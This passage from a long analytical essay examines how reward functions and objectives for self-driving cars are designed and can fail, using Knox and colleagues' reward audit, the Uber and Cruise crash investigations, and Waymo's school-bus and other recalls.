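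The reply is sound in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They leave it to future work to show that a learner can succeed with a properly strict reward. In a lecture, Knox also warns about clipping, a setting in some learning programs that limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes a penalty of 1, the same size as a one-point reward for arriving.

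### Points for technique, and missing concerns

Thirteen of the 19 papers gave points for how the car drove, such as staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and two more arguably did. One reward took away points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the ten papers studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or used a safe method such as a potential-based bonus. The one loophole in the audit also came from shaping. A racing program was rewarded for staying near the middle of the track, and its designers reported that this kept it from driving the best line.

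Knox and colleagues distinguish lane-keeping from real costs such as fuel. A penalty for fuel use can also make a car less safe, by discouraging it from accelerating out of danger. But with the right weights, giving up some of one real concern to gain more of another makes the drive better overall. Lane-keeping has no value of its own, so a car that gives up safety to stay in the centre of its lane gains nothing that anyone wants.

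The auditors judged that all ten rewards left out at least one important concern, though they call this judgement highly subjective. Most of the rewards covered time, collisions and progress.

Adding a missing concern to a reward requires a way to measure it, and the obvious measure may be wrong. If progress is measured as the fraction of the route completed, a car that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service. Obeying the law is even harder to measure, because the penalties include fines, lost time and perhaps prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Adding terms can also count the same harm twice, as when a reward includes both a collision penalty and the cost of repairs.

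Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end a trip. These details can change the objective. In the intersection task, the time limit is 20 seconds when the car has a clear view and 60 seconds when something blocks it. With the longer limit, a car that never moves loses 3 points instead of 1. If the other scores stay the same, including the collision penalty, the indifference point falls from 0.835 to 0.651, so the car can crash on one turn in three before staying put scores better.

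### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted it until the trained car drove satisfactorily. This probably explains why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. Adjusting the reward this way also fitted it to one learning program, one simulator and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the ones they used for tuning. If so, the final training optimises the reward more strongly than the runs the designers used to tune it.

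*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid world, with food in one corner and water in another, to test whether this matters. A program in this world can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

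The researchers compared 5,196 such functions under different learning algorithms and settings. Some rewards that led to high true scores under one setting led to low scores under another. The rankings of the rewards under different settings were largely uncorrelated, so how well a reward worked in one test was a poor guide to how well it would work in another.

They then asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward, making it suit their own choice of algorithm or settings at the expense of others. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to the experts' tendency to grade each situation by how good it seemed, whereas the program adds up the grades over time. If being hungry but not thirsty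 earns as much as being fed, for example, the program can stand at the water and drink until the time runs out.

We can't tell from a grid world how often this happens with cars, and a driving team would have more time than the experts did. But a driving reward has more than the four numbers this task required, and it must cover far more situations. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

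Knox and colleagues accept two uses of the method. Designers may tune a shaping bonus kept separate from the true reward, and they may revise the true reward when watching the car changes their minds about what they want. Knox's lecture recommends writing the true reward first, preferably so that its total has a plain meaning. For example, if a program loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, its total is the negative of the number of steps it took.

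### Pricing everything in dollars

Weights are hard to choose partly because the concerns come in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring all of them in money, so that a trip's score is the expected net benefit to everyone it affects. For deaths, they would use the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to compare spending with small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. If a change lowers the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, the department counts the benefit as one statistical life, or $11.6 million.

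Suppose a ten-mile trip is worth $20 to its passenger after all other costs. The trip breaks even with staying at home when the chance of a death is $20 / $11.6 million, or about 1.7 in a million. That is 17 deaths per 100 million miles, about 16 times the American rate of 1.09 in 2013. (The department revises its figure from time to time, and a higher one lowers the break-even rate in proportion.) A reward in dollars would therefore score taking the trip above staying at home even if the car were far deadlier than human drivers.

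This looks like a failure of the third check, but the break-even point only determines whether the car should make the trip. An optimiser also has to choose how to make it. At the human death rate, the expected cost of deaths on a ten-mile trip is about $1.26, so halving the risk is worth 63 cents. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the car should accept a delay of almost two minutes to halve the risk.

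Converting weights to money also shows which ones only look cautious. In the delivery van example, a penalty of 20,000 points made the car wait. If each step lasts three seconds and time is worth $20 an hour, one point is worth 1.7 cents, and the penalty for a head-on collision is equivalent to $333. If one such collision in a hundred killed somebody, the deaths alone would justify a penalty of about 7 million points.

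Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy this way. Injuries, fear and delays to other people would all need prices too. Adding up everyone's gains and losses may also be unfair, because it lets a passenger's $20 offset a risk to a cyclist who gets nothing from the trip. Some designers avoid setting an exchange rate by ranking their objectives.

### Newer rewards

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. Their reward gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A parked car scores 0. On these terms alone, the indifference point for collisions with vehicles is an arrival rate of 10/35, or 0.286, so a car could hit another vehicle on 71% of its trips and still match a parked car's score on average.

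The full reward is even more lenient. Its speed term is worth up to 0.7 points per step, and the simulator runs ten steps per second, so a car at the desired speed earns 7 points a second and recovers the penalty for hitting a vehicle in about 1.4 seconds. A smooth drive that ends in a crash after ten seconds scores about 60. As with seven of the nine rewards in the audit, there is no indifference point, because that drive scores higher than staying parked.

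But this reward is only half of the objective. Li and Okhrin also calculate a cost from the probability and severity of possible collisions, with terms for the average risk to road users, the inequality between their risks and the worst harm to any of them. The program has to maximize the reward while keeping the total cost, *D*, below a limit, *η*. In training it maximizes

*J* − *λ*(*D* − *η*),

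and raises the multiplier *λ* whenever the cost is over the limit. Danger therefore has no fixed price. If the car takes too many risks, the price rises until taking them no longer pays.

In 75 scenes not used in training, the average risk score for other road users was 0.398 with the reward alone and 0.071 with the strictest limit. Subtracting the same cost from the reward at a fixed weight gave a score of 0.158. In the four scenes the researchers describe in detail, the car trained on the reward alone crashed in two, and the car trained with the limit crashed in none.

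This car's safety therefore depends mostly on the separate limit, and it would be unfair to judge the system by an audit of the reward alone. But the designers still had to choose the limit. They tried 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0 on their own risk scale, which does not convert readily into collisions per kilometre, so it is hard to tell whether any of these limits would satisfy the third check.

Trial and error also persists, and the 2026 work on cars that left the road relied on it. Two papers are too few to show a trend, but neither suggests that designers now routinely check a reward before training with it.

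Researchers have made more progress on measuring how well a reward matches what people want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a person's ranking of possible outcomes, including uncertain ones, with the ranking that the reward produces. This extends the second and third checks from a few hand-picked drives to as many comparisons as the person will make. The result can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. That is a serious limitation for rare crashes, because few people reliably know how much delay they would accept to reduce crashes from one in 100,000 trips to one in 200,000.

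## The Uber crash in Tempe and the Cruise crash in San Francisco

Companies rarely publish the objectives programmed into their cars, so outsiders can't audit them as Knox and colleagues audited published rewards. Crash investigators can learn more, because companies give them the car's records and explain design choices. In two cases, investigators described in detail what a car's software was built to do in the seconds around a collision. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into the taxi's lane. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that she survived.

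### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo SUV running a driving system that Uber was still developing, with a test operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes software that followed a mapped route, predicted where nearby objects would go, and adjusted the car's speed or steering if a predicted path crossed the car's.

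The predictions depended on an object's label and its earlier positions. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking. It could still predict from a pedestrian's movement that she would cross, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

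| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
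| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it relabelled her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which would have shown she was crossing. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, with the car travelling at 43 mph, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

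Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### The suppressed second

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding one of two braking limits. The first was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road. The second was a jerk, or rate of increase in deceleration, of 5 metres per second cubed.

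When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. If the hazard remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

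Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a real concern. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars in the preceding 18 months, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not report how many of these followed needless braking. Cruise later had to fix the same kind of fault in 1,194 of its driving systems. According to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which increased the risk of a crash.

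The delay therefore set a price on collisions relative to needless braking, a trade-off that designers of aircraft alarms also face. Let *q* be the share of emergency alerts that are real, *h* the chance that the operator reacts in time, *C* the cost of a collision and *F* the cost of braking hard for nothing. If immediate braking would prevent the collision, waiting is the better choice on average only when

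*q*(1 − *h*)*C* < (1 − *q*)*F*.

Suppose one alert in 1,000 is real. If an attentive operator catches 99 out of 100 real emergencies, waiting is better as long as a collision is less than 99,900 times as bad as a needless stop. If a distracted operator catches only half, that limit falls to 1,998, so a delay that was sensible with the attentive operator can be reckless.

Uber's engineers chose the delay and the braking limits, but a separate operational decision affected *h*. In the autumn of 2017, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. It gave the remaining operator a tablet that made recording unusual events easier but required looking away from the road. Removing the second person could make the delay more dangerous even if the software stayed the same.

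The operator in Tempe looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also cited research showing that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails, so *h* tends to fall as the driving software improves.

### What the delay cost

Removing only the delay would not have changed the car's response, because Uber had also programmed its software not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The software would have calculated at once that braking within its limits could not prevent the collision, and would have slowed the car gradually.

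The car's recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would have hit the woman at roughly 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the jerk limit, which restricts how abruptly the car can brake, from 5 to 20. With the higher limit, the impact speed would have been about 22 or 23 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes. The jerk limit therefore affected the impact speed more than one might expect from a setting that sounds like a matter of comfort.

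The Volvo's own emergency braking system had a different rule, which allowed braking to soften an impact. Uber switched that system off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

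After the crash, Uber removed the delay in stages and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It resolved the radar and braking conflicts so that Volvo's system could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The result therefore doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

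### A pedestrian under the car

The most detailed account of the San Francisco crash is Cruise (2024), which the company filed with a California regulator. It consists of a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired, and an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The redactions cover most of the description of how the car planned its movements, so the public can see which manoeuvre the car selected but not how it scored the alternatives.

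The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. She landed in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her 2.9 seconds after the first impact. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision.

Exponent's own figures make the second conclusion doubtful. It calculated that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact, so the car had 2.1 seconds to start braking after the Nissan hit her. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either would enter the car's path, not what might happen if they collided. The car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph and began braking only a quarter of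 a second before it hit her.

A separate part of the software controlled what the car did next. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a manoeuvre meant to minimize safety risks and other disruption after a collision. The car would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact had occurred and how severe the impact seemed.

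The software located the impact using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was lying so low that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but for this side impact the rules called for it to stop in the outermost lane.

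The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then started moving again and reached 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs, which the software detected briefly but did not track. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

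After a collision, the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The car would therefore still have pulled over even if the software had recognised the woman correctly, unless it had also located her correctly.

### Pulling over as a fallback objective

Automated cars need a state to fall back to when they can't continue, because there may be nobody inside to take over. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition, and a common example is being parked at the roadside. An Arizona order quoted by the NTSB defines it as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that a driverless car reaches when its driving system fails.

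Cruise also applied this idea after collisions, by having the car move out of active traffic if possible. This makes sense for the crashes its designers presumably had in mind, such as a scrape with another vehicle on a busy street, because a car that stays in its lane may get hit again and will hold up everyone behind it.

But being out of traffic is only a proxy for low risk. Suppose a stopped car has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing another injury if it stays in its lane, and that moving it would injure anyone trapped underneath just as badly. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below one in 1,000. That is a reasonable assumption after a scrape with a van, but not after the car has hit a person, at least until somebody has looked. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

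For both cars, the value of waiting for more information depended on what the car would be doing in the meantime. The Cruise car had already stopped, so waiting a few more seconds would have done little harm beyond blocking traffic, and would have given its remote staff a chance to look through the cameras. Uber's car waited while travelling at more than 40 mph, losing almost two metres of braking distance every tenth of a second.

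Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It reported that with the update, the car would have stayed put after the San Francisco collision. The update changed the subsystem that both detected collisions and selected the response, but the recall report does not specify which of these two functions Cruise changed. Better detection would fix cases in which the software mistakes a frontal impact for a side impact. A new rule against moving after any collision with a person would also cover cases in which the software locates the impact correctly but somebody is still in danger.

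### Whether the objectives were at fault

There is a good case that neither crash was a failure of the objective. If Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian and tracked her, it would have had several seconds to slow down gently, and the emergency rules would not have applied. Uber later simulated the crash with updated software that identified her 4.5 seconds before impact, and the simulated car braked in time. Cruise's existing rules would have produced an emergency stop if its software had located the woman correctly. Exponent identified this location error as the root cause of the dragging.

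Staffing and oversight also explain much of what happened. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 people breaking its phone policy in under a year. It had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing.

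Cruise's remote staff may have seen that something was wrong, but Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, alleging that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a faulty connection, without explaining the dragging aloud. It did not find that Cruise had intentionally misled them.

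These explanations cover what happened in each crash, but some faults would remain even with perfect perception. If a child ran out from behind a parked van, too close for Uber's car to stop within its braking limits, labelling the child correctly would not remove the one-second delay or make the car brake to soften the impact. If a Cruise car really did hit a person from the side, the person might fall in front of its rear wheels, and the car could still pull over after correctly recording a side impact.

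Uber expected perception errors and added the delay because of them. Its rules guarded against reactions to hazards that did not exist, but relied on the operator to deal with real ones. An objective for a system with unreliable sensors has to account for both kinds of error and for how well the backup works. In Tempe, I would attribute the car's failure to recognise the pedestrian to perception and prediction, and its failure to brake hard to the objective. The San Francisco case is less clear because the blacked-out pages hide how Cruise weighed the danger of moving against that of staying put.

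Neither planner is known to have used a learned reward. Cruise used machine learning to predict how people and vehicles would move, which is a different task from scoring the car's own actions. There is no evidence that an optimiser found a loophole in either case, so the crashes are not examples of specification gaming. Uber's car did what its designers had specified for an emergency, and Cruise's car carried out the manoeuvre specified for the collision its software had recorded.

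A learned policy could nevertheless arrive at Uber's rule through training. Suppose a reward function subtracts 10 points for any collision and 1 point for braking hard. When a collision is unavoidable, braking scores −11 and not braking scores −10, so an optimiser will learn not to brake. Making the collision penalty ten times larger does not help, because it applies whether or not the car brakes. The penalty has to grow with the speed of impact, as it did in one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited, and braking has to reduce it by more than 1 point.

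The reward also has to cover what happens after a collision. If every simulated trip ends at the first impact, a policy gets the same score whether the car would have stayed still afterward or driven on with someone underneath. To teach the policy the difference, designers have to continue the simulation past the crash, include people who may be trapped, and penalize any further injury.

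## Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo trains its driving software with rewards and penalties. During the 2025–26 school year, its driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Nobody reported an injury, but Waymo had to explain the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and described a conflict between two of the software's objectives.

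When children are getting on or off, an American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until the bus turns its signals off. The rule is strict because children may cross in front of the bus, where other drivers can't see them.

### From the first reports to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus, near the children, and down its left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA investigators reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering two million miles a week had probably done this before. Atlanta's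 schools counted six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses. Its letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), reports 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

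On 10 December, Waymo recalled the driving software in 3,067 cars. It had already installed the fix, car by car, between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five later violations may have involved cars still running the old version. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that he believed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

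In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. Education Week (2026) reported that the NTSB opened its own inquiry on 23 January. By March the district had issued 25 tickets.

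On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA said it acted because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

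These statements are compatible because the period after the repair was much longer than the few weeks between the faulty release and the repair, so most incidents could fall in it even if the rate had dropped. In Austin, where cameras produced the earlier tickets, a fall from 1.5 violations a week to none would be real evidence of improvement if the cameras are still running. A lack of citations is weaker evidence where buses have no cameras, or during the summer, when schools are closed.

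The local counts differ from NHTSA's. Austin had recorded 25 violations by March and Atlanta nine by January, and at least 25 of these 34 had happened by 20 November. NHTSA must therefore know of many later incidents missing from these counts. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found that NHTSA marked both the total and the number the manufacturer reported as confidential in its filing.

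### Two aims and a new prediction method

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. It had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a car yielding to a school bus might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, the car drove on to get out of the way.

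This feature was not new, but according to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and the software then sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking a priority vehicle.

A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose an objective subtracts 8 points for passing a stopped school bus and 10 points for holding up a priority vehicle. If the software estimates a 10% chance that the car is in the priority vehicle's way, the expected penalty for waiting is 1 point, so the car waits. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 90%, the expected penalty is 9 points, so the car passes the bus. The weights are unchanged and were wrong from the start, but the old predictions never produced a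 case in which the error mattered. Waymo has not said whether its software uses weights like these, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

Both aims are reasonable. A car that sits in front of a bus trying to pull out, or in the path of an ambulance, causes delay or worse. But the law doesn't let a driver weigh that delay against the duty to stay stopped for a school bus. Engineers could settle this conflict by raising the penalty for passing from 8 points to 1,000, but they would have to check the new penalty against everything else in the sum. They could also rank the rules so that one always takes priority. Waymo's description of its repair resembles a ranking, since the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

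The aim of not blocking buses may also have been badly defined. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman points out that a school bus won't leave until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals. Until then, a waiting car can't delay it. If the software had counted a car as blocking a bus only when the bus was ready to leave, the two aims would not have conflicted over the school bus itself. They could still conflict if, for example, an ambulance came up behind the waiting car.

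### Violations with other causes

The fault Waymo identified can't explain every violation. Its engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in how often its cars passed school buses, which implies that some had done so before the increase. Atlanta's count of violations starts in May and Austin's in August, but the faulty release wasn't widely used until mid-September. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the two districts had recorded 25 violations by 20 November.

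Koopman also objects that the explanation doesn't match many of the videos. It describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off, but in many incidents the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. Waymo first explained the Atlanta incident differently. According to Gear Crushers, a spokesperson said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car's sensors could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, which would be a failure of perception. The recall report lists a first known event on the same date but doesn't identify it as the Atlanta incident.

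The violation of 12 January had another cause, a remote agent's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a street in Austin. The car sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

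In this case the software correctly asked whether the bus's signals were on, but a remote worker wrongly answered that they were off. Ranking the school bus rule above every other aim would not have helped, because the software would still have accepted that answer. Waymo could instead let remote staff confirm that a car should wait, but not overrule the sensors when they detect a stop arm. That would leave some cars stranded behind harmless objects that the sensors mistake for stop arms. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo for the criteria by which its software or remote staff may send a car past a stopped school bus.

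Putting the two aims in the right order therefore removes only one of at least three causes, which may be why the violations continued. NHTSA is still investigating the later incidents and has not published a cause.

### Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo outlined its training method in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which describes three systems built on one large model. The Driver generates the car's movements. The Simulator creates artificial streets, with weather, traffic and sensor readings, where the Driver can practise. The Critic evaluates the driving and identifies mistakes.

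The Driver learns in two loops. In the first, it is trained by reinforcement learning in the Simulator. In the second, the Critic searches records of real journeys for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training examples. Waymo then tests the retrained Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the mistake has gone, and releases it only if it passes a safety review. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. On the road, a separate validation layer, a kind of safety monitor, checks the paths that the Driver proposes.

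The outline says that Waymo trains the Driver to be safe, comfortable and compliant, but it doesn't give the reward, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward contributed to the school bus violations. In its recall report, Waymo refers to "features" designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles. These could be hand-written rules, terms in the reward or both. Koopman, who has no inside knowledge of the software, speculates that the trouble came from a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into a planned path.

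The design has a potential weakness, visible from outside, in that it uses the Critic to produce training signals, find mistakes in the driving records and confirm that repairs work. If the Critic rated driving past a school bus as proper courtesy to a priority vehicle, the same error could affect all three tasks. There is no evidence that this happened, and Waymo's own monitoring detected the event of 22 September.

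The validation layer is harder to assess because Waymo doesn't list its rules. A rule against passing an extended stop arm would have stopped the car whenever the sensors recognised the arm, regardless of what the Driver had learned. Either the layer had no such rule or the rule did not work in these cases.

### Floods, roadworks and rolling stops

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed.

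The sensors had worked, so the fault lay in the response. Waymo's filing doesn't give a cause, but a weighted sum can easily produce this behaviour. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for stopping on a fast road, because another vehicle might hit the car from behind, and 100 points for driving into deep water. If the software estimates a 5% chance of deep water, driving on has an expected penalty of 5 points and scores better than stopping. Slowing down reduces the penalty further if the water turns out to be shallow. Continuing would be the right choice if these numbers were right, but passing a stopped school bus is illegal whatever odds the software estimates.

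A simple rule is also harder to write for floods than for school buses. A stop arm is either out or in, but a car that stopped for every large puddle would be useless in the rain, and perhaps dangerous. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

A recall of 3,871 cars that summer is closer to the school bus case. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed such events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. Avoiding hazards, though sensible in itself, could take priority over staying out of a closed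 lane. The repair changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

Waymo restricted its operations after both of these problems, on the day of the flood incident and for several weeks on freeways, but it did not do so for the school buses. The Austin district's request would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours, and Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk. Koopman argues that Waymo could have looked for narrower measures, such as avoiding school bus stops at their scheduled times or treating every stopped school bus as if its signals were on.

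Tesla's rolling stops differ from all of these because Tesla intended them. A test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver had to supervise, could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only on slower streets and when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many people drive this way, but the law requires a complete stop. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

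Comparing those cars with Tesla's specification would have revealed no fault, because they did what the designers wanted, even though it was against the law. In the school bus cases, Waymo itself accepted that its cars should have stayed where they were.

### Few injuries and repeated violations

When reporters asked about the school buses, Waymo often replied with its overall safety record. Its latest figures cover five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

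Waymo estimates the human figure from police reports and the distances people drive in the same areas. Because many people don't report minor crashes, it also applies a 32% correction for unreported injuries, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

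The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the institute started with 736 federal reports of crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

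The institute got its mileage figures from Waymo, and its data end before the release that caused the school bus fault. Even so, the close agreement on injury crashes is good evidence that the fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

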